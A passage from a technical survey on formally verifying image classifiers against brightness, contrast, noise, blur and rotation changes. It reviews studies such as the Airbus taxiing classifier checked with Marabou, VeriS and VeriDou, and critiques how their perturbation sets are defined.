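|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (full colour circle = 6) | 0.00316 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation | 0.00167 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness | 0.00043 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

For lightness, keeping the link increases the provable change about a hundredfold, and splitting the range increases it another fivefold. The result is close to the best possible, since errors begin at 0.263 on average. Giving each pixel its own range, in proportion to how far it can really move, raised the figure for independent pixels only to 0.001, so losing the link is a much bigger problem than the width of the ranges. All these figures are somewhat too high, because each test considered only one randomly chosen wrong class.

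Splitting helps partly because a lightness change follows a bent path through the space of images. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that when a verifier based on linear relaxation certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every mixture of those images. If the network assigns any of those mixtures to another class, the pass must fail. Shorter stretches of the path produce fewer such mixtures. A plain brightness shift avoids this problem because a mixture of two brightness shifts is also a brightness shift.

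### Clipping, exposure and added noise

A shift of 0.5 takes a pixel from 0.8 to 1.3, but a camera would record 1. Mohapatra and colleagues include this clipping in their layer for joint brightness and contrast changes, using the identity

$$\min(\max(z, 0), 1) = \text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z - 1)$$

Clipping pixel values to [0, 1] adds two ReLUs per pixel. If it is left out, the clipped image lies outside the verified set, so the proof doesn't cover it. Clipping also destroys detail. After a brightness shift of 0.5, pixels of 0.8 and 0.95 still differ by 0.15, but clipping makes both white. An overexposed photograph can therefore lose edges that a classifier needs, while a proof that omits clipping covers only an image that still has them.

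The additive formula also describes changes in exposure poorly. Doubling the exposure time doubles the light at every pixel, which is a contrast change with $\mu = 0$. The change is still multiplicative after a tone curve raises the values to the power 1/2.2, but the factor falls from 2 to about 1.37. Adding a constant better describes an offset in the electronics or uniform stray light in an image without a tone curve.

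Real images also contain noise. Brightness and per-pixel noise $n_i$ fit in one linear layer, $x_i + n_i + b$, in whichever order they occur. With contrast the order matters. If the noise comes first, the altered pixel is

$$\mu + c\,(x_i + n_i - \mu)$$

which contains the product $c\,n_i$ of two unknowns. Most verifiers accept only linear layers and ReLUs, so Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, conclude that there is no immediate way to combine contrast with noise.

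If the noise is added after the contrast change, the result $\mu + c\,(x_i - \mu) + n_i$ is linear again, so a linear layer can represent it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had already built their networks in this order. The same layer can also cover noise that comes first. If $|n_i| \le \epsilon$ and $c \le 1 + \gamma$, then $c\,n_i$ has magnitude at most $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$, so a proof that allows later noise of that size also holds for noise of up to $\epsilon$ added before or after the contrast change. This over-approximates the noise, but only slightly when $\gamma$ is small.

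However, including noise can dominate the result. On an MNIST network with 93% accuracy, Kouvaros and Lomuscio found only 2 of 100 images robust to brightness shifts of 0.01 to 0.03 combined with contrast factors of 0.99 to 1.01. Their construction places a noise layer after every transformation, so these failures may be due more to pixels varying freely than to the changes in brightness or contrast.

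### The Airbus taxiing classifier

The study by Elboher and colleagues is one of the few to apply these encodings to industrial data. Airbus had recorded video on 400 flights and wanted a classifier that could warn pilots of objects on the ground during taxiing. The researchers cut out grey images of 224 by 224 pixels, each centred on one object, and shrank them to 32 by 32. A network with about 8,000 ReLUs sorted them into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). The network was a prototype that Airbus doesn't intend to use in products.

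For each correctly classified image, the team wanted to determine whether the classifier was robust to each combination of L-infinity noise of radius 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 and brightness shifts of up to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. They used Marabou, a complete verifier, with a limit of 22,500 seconds (over six hours) per query and 80 hours per image.

That would take about 30 queries per image, but many of the answers follow from others. A counterexample at one noise radius and brightness range also refutes every larger combination, and a proof covers every smaller one. The search starts with the most noise and no brightness change. After a counterexample, it marks all larger brightness ranges at that noise radius as refuted and moves to the next lower radius. After a proof, it marks all smaller radii at that brightness range as proved and moves to the next larger range. The search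 therefore follows the border between proved and refuted combinations, which takes about 10 queries on this grid if none times out. Marabou ran 13,231 queries, about 12 per image, and the search inferred the other 59% of the results.

The table shows how many images Marabou proved robust, out of the 1,097 that it finished within the overall time limit:

| Noise radius | No shift | Shift up to 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
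|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 1,044 | 1,013 | 988 | 958 |
| 0.05 | 235 | 194 | 146 | 100 | 69 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without noise, 87% of the images keep their classification under every brightness shift up to half the full scale. The shifts are unclipped, so this is not a guarantee for overexposed pictures. With noise of radius 0.05 and no shift, the proved share is only 21%. But Marabou found counterexamples for just 325 images (30%) at that radius and left 537 undecided, so the low proved share reflects the verifier's limits as much as the network's weakness. The result is clearer at radius 0.1, where Marabou found counterexamples for 829 images.

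In the last row, the number of proofs rises from 1 to 2 as the shift grows from 0.1 to 0.2, even though any image that is robust to the larger shift is also robust to the smaller one. The search evidently did not use proofs for larger shifts to resolve timeouts at smaller ones.

These results are better evidence than the competition benchmarks that having many free parameters makes verification hard, because the network, images and verifier are the same. Marabou decided every case when brightness was the only parameter, and the proofs it computed took 70 to 84 seconds on average. It failed to decide half the images when 1,024 pixels were free to vary within a radius of 0.05, although the brightness ranges were two to ten times as wide as that radius.

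For contrast, the team fixed $\mu$ at 0.2585 and used a binary search over nine values of $\gamma$. Marabou proved 1,103 of the 1,145 images robust at $\gamma = 0.1$, 839 at 0.5 and 241 at 0.9, with no more than three undecided at any value. The range for $\gamma = 0.9$ includes $c = 0.1$, where differences between pixels shrink to a tenth of their original size and an aircraft looks much like an empty patch of tarmac. At $c = 0$ every image would be identical, so the network could be right about only one class. The 241 images proved robust at $\gamma = 0.9$ may be mostly from the class the network assigns to plain grey.

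Verification cannot always cover wide brightness ranges. *VerifIoU* (2024) considers a shift of only 0.002, half a brightness level, for a small network that locates the runway during a landing approach. Even with this small shift, verification flagged the network as unstable when the aircraft was far away.

### Is the classifier really more vulnerable to noise?

Elboher and colleagues conclude that their classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They find this reassuring because engineers can reduce sensor noise but cannot predict the light at an airport.

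The direction of this result was certain in advance, because any classifier would have looked at least as vulnerable to noise as to brightness or contrast changes of equal size. A brightness shift of at most $\epsilon$ lies inside the noise ball of radius $\epsilon$, so any brightness counterexample is also a noise counterexample. A contrast change moves a pixel by $|c - 1|\,|x_i - \mu|$, which is at most $0.74\gamma$ for this $\mu$, so it also lies inside the noise ball of radius $\gamma$.

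The gap is large, with 1,073 images surviving a brightness shift of 0.1 and only 14 proved robust to noise of that radius, but comparison with a linear classifier suggests that a large gap is normal. Worst-case noise of radius $\epsilon$ lowers a linear classifier's margin by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, while a brightness shift of $\beta$ lowers it by at most $\beta\,|\sum_i w_i|$, because positive and negative weights cancel. With random weights on 1,024 pixels, the first sum is typically about 25 times the second, so a classifier that had learned nothing about lighting would tolerate brightness shifts about 25 times as large as worst-case noise. The Airbus network has counterexamples for 139 images at a shift of 0.5 and for at least 325 at a noise radius of 0.05, so it tolerates brightness shifts more than ten times as large as worst-case noise. That is no more than this rough comparison would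 lead us to expect.

The ball also does not model the sensor noise that the team discusses. The network might misclassify very few images with real sensor noise of a similar strength, and the table does not rule this out.

Comparing perturbations of unequal size can produce the opposite conclusion. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam tested small networks for chest X-rays and skin photographs and concluded that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than noise does. But they allowed shifts of 5 or 10 brightness levels and noise of only 1 to 5 levels, so most of their brightness ranges extended outside the noise ball. The study is also small, with only 20 images per setting.

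A fairer test would replace the noise ball with a random pattern $s$ of plus and minus ones and verify $x_i + b\,s_i$ for $|b| \le \beta$. This changes each pixel by as much as a brightness shift does, also has one parameter, and requires changing only the weights in the prepended layer. The set of images produced by brightness shifts and the set produced by the pattern don't contain each other, so either change could turn out to be more harmful. Repeating the test with many patterns would show whether the network handles brightness shifts better or worse than arbitrary changes of the same size.

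An engineer should base the sizes of the lighting changes and the noise on data from the aircraft. The recorded flights could supply the range of lighting, which a verifier would search for the lowest margin. Calibrating the camera could supply the noise distribution, which would be used to estimate how often the classifier fails. Airbus could then compare the two risks in units that matter to it, such as expected errors per flight.

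Elboher and colleagues describe the effect of brightness as minor, which is true without noise, but the effect is larger when noise is present. Without noise, raising the brightness shift from 0 to 0.4 produces counterexamples for 109 images. With noise of radius 0.05 already present, the same increase adds counterexamples for at least 208 images. Some images are evidently robust to either change alone but not to both together, so proving robustness to brightness and noise separately does not prove robustness to the combination.

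### Choosing between networks

A developer who has several candidate networks can avoid comparing unlike perturbations by testing all the networks on the same one. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, did this for haze, contrast and blur. They model haze as a uniform veil of colour $C$ and density $\epsilon$:

$$x'_i = (1 - \epsilon)\,x_i + \epsilon\, C$$

This is the contrast formula with $\mu = C$ and $c = 1 - \epsilon$, so this simple kind of haze needs no new method. Their contrast change instead stretches pixel values away from mid-grey by a factor of $1/(1-\epsilon)$ and clips the result.

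Six networks were trained to distinguish seven German speed-limit signs, and the best network depended on the perturbation. The most accurate on clean images (98.8%) also did best at most levels of haze, but its sister network (98.4% on clean images) did better once the density passed about 0.7. The sister network was also better under contrast changes. One of the simpler networks tolerated haze fairly well but contrast changes poorly. These comparisons come from tests that used binary search to look for the haze density or contrast level at which each image is first misclassified, so they carry no guarantee.

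For the two smallest networks, 1A and 1B, Paterson and colleagues also ran Marabou on 30 images. The table shows the smallest change that causes an error on three of them:

| Image | L-infinity, 1A | L-infinity, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On image 4, 1B has the larger norm-ball radius, but 1A withstands more haze. On the other two images the radii are the same, yet 1A tolerates twice as much haze on one and 1B tolerates more on the other. The table contains only selected results, so it can't show how common such reversals are. It does show that the norm-ball radius is not a dependable guide to haze tolerance, even for a single pair of networks.

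Marabou and the binary search agreed about haze on all 30 images. When the experiment was repeated with CIFAR-10, they disagreed about one image. The search reported that it first failed at a haze density of 0.365, but Marabou found an error at 0.0723. The network misclassified the image at 0.0723 and 0.15, classified it correctly at 0.18 and 0.2, and misclassified it again at 0.365. The binary search started in the middle of the range, at 0.5, where the network was wrong, and then tried 0.25, where it was right. After that it tested only densities above 0.25, so it missed the earlier failure. A fine grid of tests would have caught this error, but any grid leaves gaps between its points, and with a single parameter a verifier can often check the whole range.

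## Verifying blur

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so its effect depends on the surrounding detail, whereas a brightness shift changes every pixel by the same amount. Blur barely changes a patch of plain sky but may erase a thin line. Paterson and colleagues tested, but did not verify, how much blur their traffic-sign networks tolerate. For a fixed image, blur can have a single parameter, like a brightness shift, so it is well suited to verification. It is harder to decide which blurs the perturbation set should contain, and depending on that choice, the same verifier can prove nearly every test image robust or none.

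### Blur as a weighted average

Blur, like the filter in the model of correlated noise, replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of nearby pixels. This operation is called a convolution, and its grid of weights is the kernel. For an image $I$ and a kernel $K$,

$$(I * K)[i,j] = \sum_{k,l} I[i+k,\; j+l]\; K[k,l]$$

where $k$ and $l$ count rows and columns from the centre of the kernel. The identity kernel has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, and leaves the image unchanged. A 3 by 3 box blur has nine entries of 1/9. Motion blur has equal entries along a line and zeros elsewhere.

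In motion blur, each kernel entry is the share of the exposure time that the moving camera spends at one position, so the entries are never negative and sum to one. Each blurred pixel is therefore a weighted average of the pixels in its neighbourhood. An evenly lit area keeps its brightness, and a blurred pixel is never brighter than the brightest pixel in its neighbourhood or darker than the darkest. Blur therefore avoids the clipping that complicates proofs about brightness.

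### Three sets of blurred images

Take a row of pixels in which one light pixel of 0.8 lies between dark pixels of 0.2. A classifier reports a line if the middle pixel is brighter than 0.55, so its margin is 0.25. A box blur three pixels wide has the kernel (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and lowers the middle pixel to 0.4, which causes an error. A developer might still want a proof for blur up to half strength, where the kernel is (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and the middle pixel is 0.6. There are three ways to define the perturbation set:

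- **One kernel of variable strength.** The strength $z$ runs from 0 to 0.5, and the middle pixel is $0.8 - 0.4z$.
- **A kernel box.** Each kernel entry has its own range: 2/3 to 1 for the centre and 0 to 1/6 for each side. The entries vary independently.
- **A pixel box.** Each pixel may take any value between the darkest and the brightest pixel in its neighbourhood, whatever the other pixels do.

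| Set | Free parameters, 3 by 3 kernel on a CIFAR-10 image | Lowest margin in the example | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable strength | 1 | 0.05 | the half-strength blur |
| Kernel box | 9 | −0.017 | kernel (0, 2/3, 0) |
| Pixel box | 3,072 | −0.35 | any row with a middle pixel of 0.2 |

The kernel (0, 2/3, 0) darkens the whole row by a third without blurring it. The pixel box also contains the row 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, a dark line on a light background, which no blur could produce from a light line on a dark background. The classifier is robust to the blur the developer had in mind, but a verifier would correctly report "not robust" for both larger sets.

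The sets are nested only if the bounds are wide enough. This kernel box contains all the blurs of variable strength. The pixel box contains every blur whose entries are non-negative and sum to one, but not the darkened row, whose outer pixels fall to 0.13. The pixel ranges would have to be wider still to include the whole kernel box.

### Deriving the variable-strength kernel

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, build the one-parameter set by drawing a straight line between two kernels. For a 3 by 3 motion blur at 45 degrees, the kernel must be the identity at $z = 0$ and the full blur at $z = 1$:

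$$K(0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry has the form $az + b$. For the centre, the first condition gives $b = 1$ and the second gives $a + b = 1/3$, so $a = -2/3$. For the other two entries on the diagonal, $b = 0$ and $a = 1/3$. The remaining six entries are always zero. The result is

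$$K(z) = z\,A + B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac{z}{3} \\ 0 & 1 - \tfrac{2z}{3} & 0 \\ \tfrac{z}{3} & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $B$ is the identity kernel and $A$ holds the slopes. The entries sum to one at every strength. Because convolution is linear,

$$I * K(z) = z\,(I * A) + I$$

A program computes $I * A$ once for each image with an ordinary convolution. The prepended layer then multiplies the result by $z$ and adds the original image. For a pixel of 0.9 with diagonal neighbours of 0.3 and 0.6, $I * A$ is −0.3, so the pixel becomes $0.9 - 0.3z$. At full strength ($z = 1$), it is 0.6, the average of the three values.

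The altered images lie on a straight line, as they do for brightness, so a verifier can split the range of $z$ into short pieces and bound each one.

### What "strength" means for a camera

For a kernel with three entries in a row, the strength $z$ corresponds to the length of the movement. A steady movement that smears each point over $L$ pixels, with $L$ between 1 and 3, gives the centre a weight of $1/L$. The kernel's centre weight is $1 - 2z/3$, which equals $1/L$ at half strength when the smear is 1.5 pixels.

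The correspondence fails for longer kernels. At half strength, a nine-entry motion blur has a centre weight of 0.56 and eight other weights of 0.06. This is the blur from a camera that stays still for half the exposure and moves during the other half. A steady movement over five pixels gives five weights of 0.2, which the nine-entry blur does not produce at any strength. A proof for every strength of a nine-pixel blur therefore does not cover an ordinary five-pixel blur.

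The same derivation can get around this because the starting kernel need not be the identity. A straight line from the three-entry kernel to the five-entry kernel passes through every steady movement of between three and five pixels. Four such lines, from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 9 pixels, would cover every length up to nine, and each needs only one parameter. Brückner and Lomuscio did not test this, but it requires no new kind of verifier.

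Their kernels are also the same everywhere in the picture. Real blur often varies, for instance when a car moves through a still street or when only the background is out of focus. The algebra does not require a uniform kernel. For any fully altered version $x^*$ of an image $x$, the mixture $x + z(x^* - x)$ is linear in $z$, so a developer can use whatever blur model suits the camera. (In veriFIRE, a project covered in the next section, the manufacturer supplied the blur model.)

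### Results for variable-strength blur

Brückner and Lomuscio tested box blur, sharpening and motion blur at four angles, with kernels 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels wide. Their largest network was a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, which they trained on CIFAR-10. They chose 50 images that it classified correctly and ran Venus, a verifier that combines mixed-integer programming with bound propagation. The table shows how many of the 50 it proved robust for every strength up to the stated limit:

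| Change | 3 by 3, up to 0.2 | 3 by 3, up to 1 | 9 by 9, up to 0.2 | 9 by 9, up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 46 | 32 | 46 | 10 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 47 | 42 | 45 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 46 | 40 | 46 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 90° | 46 | 42 | 46 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 135° | 46 | 35 | 45 | 21 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 46 | 46 | 40 |

For the 9 by 9 box blur at full strength, Venus proved robustness for 10 images and found counterexamples for the other 40. No query timed out. The average time per image ranged from about 75 seconds to five minutes, and the limit was 30 minutes. Getting an answer for every image is unusual with a network of this size. In the verification competition, many norm-ball problems on smaller networks went unsolved. Brückner and Lomuscio found that the width and strength of the blur affected the results much more than network size did.

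The 40 failures under the strongest blur may not reflect a fault in the network, because a 9 by 9 average removes most of the detail from a picture only 32 pixels wide. A person might misjudge some of these images too. More surprisingly, most columns have four failures at strength 0.2, whether the kernel is narrow or wide, and even when the images are sharpened. Perhaps a few images lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any change causes an error, but the counts do not show whether the same images fail each time.

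The proofs for sharpening concern images that a file could not store, because the linear layer does not clip pixel values. The 3 by 3 sharpening kernel has a 2 in the centre and −1/4 on each of the four sides, so it turns a pixel of 0.9 surrounded by pixels of 0.3 into 1.5.

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* found a similar pattern with other verifiers. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses the term "structural robustness" for robustness to changes that alter many inputs in a coordinated way. It separates changes that apply one kernel everywhere, such as blur, from changes that vary with position, such as speeding up parts of a recording. Its tool, VeriS, draws the same line from the original input to the fully altered one and passes the problem to an existing verifier. On 1,620 motion-blur problems for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks,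 NeuralSAT produced these results within 30 seconds per problem:

| Strength up to | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| 1 | 202 | 294 | 44 |

In the same study, α,β-CROWN solved 77% to 81% of the blur problems when it split the range of $z$, and 65% to 70% when it split ReLUs. This difference supports the earlier explanation of why a small number of free parameters helps.

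The study reports that VeriS verifies 78% of 5,508 specifications, which include speech and heart recordings, but this figure counts counterexamples as well as proofs. Proofs alone make up 64%. The only position-dependent changes tested were time-warps of recordings, where the verifier solved 49% of the problems, so the tests give no evidence about blur that varies across a picture.

### How the result depends on blur angle

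Blur angle makes little difference to the ResNet18 results at full width, but a large difference to those for small MNIST networks. Brückner and Lomuscio ran 45 queries on three such networks. With nine-entry kernels at full strength, Venus proved robustness for 36 queries under vertical blur (90°) but only 13 under blur along the diagonal from top left to bottom right (135°).

Part of this gap arises because a diagonal kernel with the same number of entries represents a longer movement. Nine entries in a row span 8 pixels from the first centre to the last, while nine along a diagonal span 11.3. Seven diagonal entries span 8.5 pixels, which makes for a fairer comparison:

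| Angle | Nine entries | Seven entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 26 | 33 |
| 45° | **16** | 30 |
| 90° | 36 | 39 |
| 135° | **13** | 22 |

Replacing the two figures in bold with those for seven diagonal entries raises the lowest number of proofs from 13 to 22 and leaves the highest at 36. Blur at 45° then no longer looks worse than horizontal blur. The remaining difference may come from handwriting. Many pen strokes are upright or lean to the right, so vertical blur smears them mostly along their length, while blur at 135° cuts across them.

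A developer who tests only horizontal blur could therefore miss the angle that matters most. Separate queries for several angles reveal such weaknesses, but they don't cover the angles in between.

### Separate bounds for every pixel

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022) earlier tried to cover all kernels of a given size at once. In *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*, they use the pixel box, in which each pixel ranges from the minimum to the maximum of its neighbourhood. Each limit can be reached on its own, because a kernel with a single 1 at the position of the darkest or brightest neighbour, and 0s elsewhere, copies that neighbour's value. The verifier then treats the problem like a norm ball with a different range for each pixel.

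A proof for this set would cover every kernel of that size with non-negative entries that sum to one, even if the kernel differed at every pixel. But such proofs are rare. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tested small networks on 50 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 images with DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxation. In the best case, DeepPoly certified only 30% of the correctly classified images.

When Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the method, Venus found a counterexample for each of the 50 ResNet18 images, even for a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The same verifier had proved 46 of these images robust to mild box blur. Both results can be true because the counterexamples lie in the pixel box but need not lie on the line of blurred images.

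The counterexamples need not come from any blur. For a counterexample on a CIFAR-10 image to be a blurred version of the original, the nine entries of a single 3 by 3 kernel would have to satisfy 3,072 equations at once, one for each pixel value. A developer can check whether such a kernel exists by solving for the best-fitting one and measuring the remaining error.

On MNIST, the set can include an entirely black image. The digits are white strokes on black, and a stroke one or two pixels wide disappears if every pixel takes the minimum of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The sets around two different thin digits may then both contain the same black image, which no classifier can label correctly as both.

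Mziou-Sallami and Adjed found that robustness falls for neighbourhoods larger than 13 by 13, except on their smallest MNIST network. They suggest that this network is insensitive to filtering because it never learned fine detail. It may instead respond too little to the digit itself. A neighbourhood of that size reaches black pixels from almost anywhere in a digit, so a certified network must give a nearly blank image the same answer as the digit.

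*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* extended the pixel box to kernels with negative entries and obtained the same result. The pixel box yielded no proofs on the 1,620 motion-blur problems, while VeriS yielded 1,099. The study calls the pixel-box counterexamples spurious because they break the link between the kernel and the pixels. They are genuine counterexamples for the pixel box, but they don't show whether the network tolerates blur.

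### VeriDou: free kernel entries and pixel noise

The same team developed a second tool, VeriDou, which uses a kernel box and adds noise. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, object that a single strength parameter forces all the entries to change in fixed proportion. It also covers only the angles that somebody chose, so a blur at 30 degrees can escape tests at 0 and 45 degrees. Blur from a vibrating camera also usually comes with sensor noise. VeriDou therefore gives each chosen kernel entry its own variable:

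$$x' = I * \Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{k,l} z_{kl}\, U_{kl}\Big) + n, \qquad l_{kl} \le z_{kl} \le u_{kl}, \qquad |n_i| \le 0.04$$

Here $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity kernel and $U_{kl}$ has a single 1 at position $(k,l)$. The noise $n$ can change each pixel by up to about ten brightness levels. The formula is linear in all the unknowns, so it fits in one prepended layer. It adds noise after blur, as happens in a camera.

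Duong and colleagues generated 14,340 problems on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with kernels 5, 7 and 9 pixels wide and a limit of 30 seconds per problem. These are α,β-CROWN's results on 300 problems with motion blur at 0 degrees:

| Perturbation set | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel of variable strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Free kernel entries | 135 | 120 | 45 |
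| Free entries, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Free entries, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The number of proofs fell from 183 to 56 with NeuralSAT and from 142 to 28 with Venus. Duong and colleagues conclude that networks which seem robust to specific blurs have weaknesses that the earlier tests miss.

### Why more counterexamples need not mean a hidden weakness

Enlarging a perturbation set can only add counterexamples, so a rise from the first row of the table to the last is expected. It could occur even with a network that tolerates real blur well. Judging the network's robustness to real blur requires checking whether the counterexamples are images that a camera might produce.

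The first row is also a weak example of apparent robustness. α,β-CROWN proved 56% of those cases and had already found counterexamples for 24%.

Most of the drop in proofs comes from the noise. Letting the kernel entries vary reduces the number of proofs by 34, and adding noise reduces it by another 85. A noise radius of 0.04 is larger than 8/255, a radius at which verifiers already fail to certify most CIFAR-10 images. The table has no row for noise alone, so it doesn't show how many of the 206 failures involve blur.

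A separate comparison that includes noise alone found counterexamples in 0% to 20% of cases for noise and 24% to 99% for the combination, depending on the network. But the figures for noise alone are the same as those in another experiment that used a radius of 0.01. If they come from the same runs, the combination was allowed four times as much noise.

The other experiment gives better evidence for VeriDou because it changes one thing at a time. On CIFAR-100, allowing free kernel entries alongside noise of radius 0.01 raised the share of cases with counterexamples from 0% to 85%. Raising the noise radius to 0.04 added only three percentage points. The kernel entries clearly matter on this benchmark, but it is still uncertain whether their effect is blur.

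### When a free kernel is not a blur

Duong and colleagues illustrate their method with a 5 by 5 kernel meant to cover motion blur at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees. They let each of the 11 entries that the line of blur could cross range from 0 to 1/5. A true five-pixel motion blur uses five entries of 1/5, which sum to one, but the set does not require that sum. If all 11 entries are 1/5, an evenly lit area becomes 2.2 times as bright. If all are 0, the picture is black, and misclassifying it does not reveal a weakness in the network.

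The general definition also adds the identity kernel, which the example leaves out. With the identity included, the kernel's entries sum to between 1 and 3.2, so every kernel in the set except the identity brightens the image.

The bounds also determine whether the set contains ordinary blur. Duong and colleagues prove that free kernel entries can express every blur of variable strength. To turn the identity into a five-pixel motion blur, the centre must fall from 1 to 1/5, so its variable must reach −4/5. The proof uses negative values, but the example's range of 0 to 1/5 excludes them. With the identity added, the example set therefore contains no motion blur. Without it, the set contains the full-strength blurs along the pixel rows and diagonals, but not the milder ones or the original image.

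So the lemma holds only if the bounds are wide enough, and Duong and colleagues do not state the bounds they used for the motion-blur table. The experiment with noise of radius 0.01 used kernel bounds of 0.1. If that means each entry may rise or fall by 0.1, the set covers a five-pixel motion blur only up to one-eighth of full strength. The five entries along the line, varying together, would also be able to make the picture half as bright or one and a half times as bright. These brightness changes alone could well increase the number of counterexamples.

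*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* gives this problem as one reason VeriS uses a single variable, since several free variables may not sum to one and could produce spurious solutions.

### Undecided cases and the similarity filter

The counts also depend on how well the verifier handles larger sets. In another test, Duong and colleagues freed between 20% and 100% of the entries in arbitrary kernels. In one group of 300 problems, α,β-CROWN's counterexamples fell from 81 to 58 as the share of free entries grew, while undecided cases rose from 87 to 168. If the larger selections include the smaller ones, the true number of counterexamples cannot have fallen, and the verifier found fewer of them within 30 seconds.

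The supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* describes the fall from 169 to 50 proofs as a fall in "robustness accuracy" from 56.3% to 16.7%, which counts undecided cases as failures. If all of those cases could be robust, the true number of robust cases is between 169 and 227 for the single kernel and between 50 and 94 for the largest set, so the drop is large however the undecided cases turn out.

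Duong and colleagues partly answer the objection that their counterexamples are unrealistic. In the comparison across networks, they counted only counterexamples with an LPIPS score of at most 0.4. LPIPS uses the internal features of a neural network to measure how different two images look, and is zero for identical images. They also report typical scores of about 0.8 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

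The filter should remove black and badly overexposed pictures, so the remaining errors are probably on pictures that a person could still recognise. Misclassifying those pictures is a real defect in the network. But a picture can look like the original without being a blurred version of it. Norm-ball counterexamples, for instance, often look almost identical to the original, yet cameras do not produce them. Duong and colleagues do not mention the filter in connection with the motion-blur table. The filter also does not make proofs easier, because it discards counterexamples after the verifier has found them, and a proof must still cover every image in the unfiltered set.

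### Keeping the sum equal to one

A small change would remove the brightness problem. Instead of adding weight freely, each variable can move weight from the centre of the kernel to another position:

$$K = \mathrm{Id} + \sum_{(k,l) \ne \text{centre}} z_{kl}\,(U_{kl} - \mathrm{Id})$$

The entries now sum to one for all values of the variables, and the formula is still linear. Brückner and Lomuscio's method already allows several variables, so an ordinary prepended layer can represent the formula. In the three-pixel example, this change excludes the kernel (0, 2/3, 0) and raises the lowest margin from −0.017 back to 0.05.

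For the 5 by 5 example, this leaves ten variables. If all of them reached 1/5, the centre would fall to −1, so the verifier would also have to limit their sum to one. The set would then contain only brightness-preserving averages, including motion blur at angles between 0 and 45 degrees. It would still contain kernels that no steady movement produces, such as one that spreads the light evenly over all 11 positions.

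Verification over ten variables should be manageable, though probably slower than over one, since halving every range once gives 1,024 parts instead of two. Adding independent noise at every pixel brings back thousands of free parameters and the difficulties of verifying over a norm ball.

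## Verifying geometric changes and measured sensor effects

Blur can be modeled by a prepended layer because each altered pixel is a linear function of the blur strength, but pixels do not change linearly with the angle of rotation. Interpolating linearly between a photograph and a copy rotated by 10 degrees produces double exposures, none of which is the photograph rotated by 5 degrees. The same problem arises when a camera moves to a new viewpoint, or when a lens spreads a point of light differently depending on where it lands. To handle such changes, researchers have either computed bounds on every pixel as a function of the parameters or trained a small network to imitate the physics and placed it in front of the classifier.

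### Why pixel values bend

To rotate an image by an angle $\varphi$, a program goes through the pixels of the new image and works out where each one came from. Measured from the centre, the pixel at $(u, v)$ came from

$$(u\cos\varphi + v\sin\varphi,\; -u\sin\varphi + v\cos\varphi)$$

This point usually lies between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four around it (bilinear interpolation). If the point is a fraction $s$ of the way across and $t$ of the way up between pixels $p_{00}$, $p_{10}$, $p_{01}$ and $p_{11}$, the new value is

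$$(1-s)(1-t)\,p_{00} + s(1-t)\,p_{10} + (1-s)t\,p_{01} + st\,p_{11}$$

The sine, the cosine and the product $st$ all make the value a curved function of the angle. The curve also has kinks, because the value depends on a different set of four pixels each time the point crosses into the next square.

A sideways shift shows the kinks on their own. Take the row from the blur example, with one light pixel of 0.8 among dark pixels of 0.2, and shift it to the right by $t$ pixels. The pixel to the right of the line brightens to 0.8 as the line arrives and darkens again as it leaves. Its value is $0.2 + 0.6t$ up to $t = 1$ and $1.4 - 0.6t$ from there to $t = 2$. A verifier could bound this value in several ways:

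| Bounds for shifts of 0 to 2 pixels | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| One line below, one above | 0.2 | 0.8 on average |
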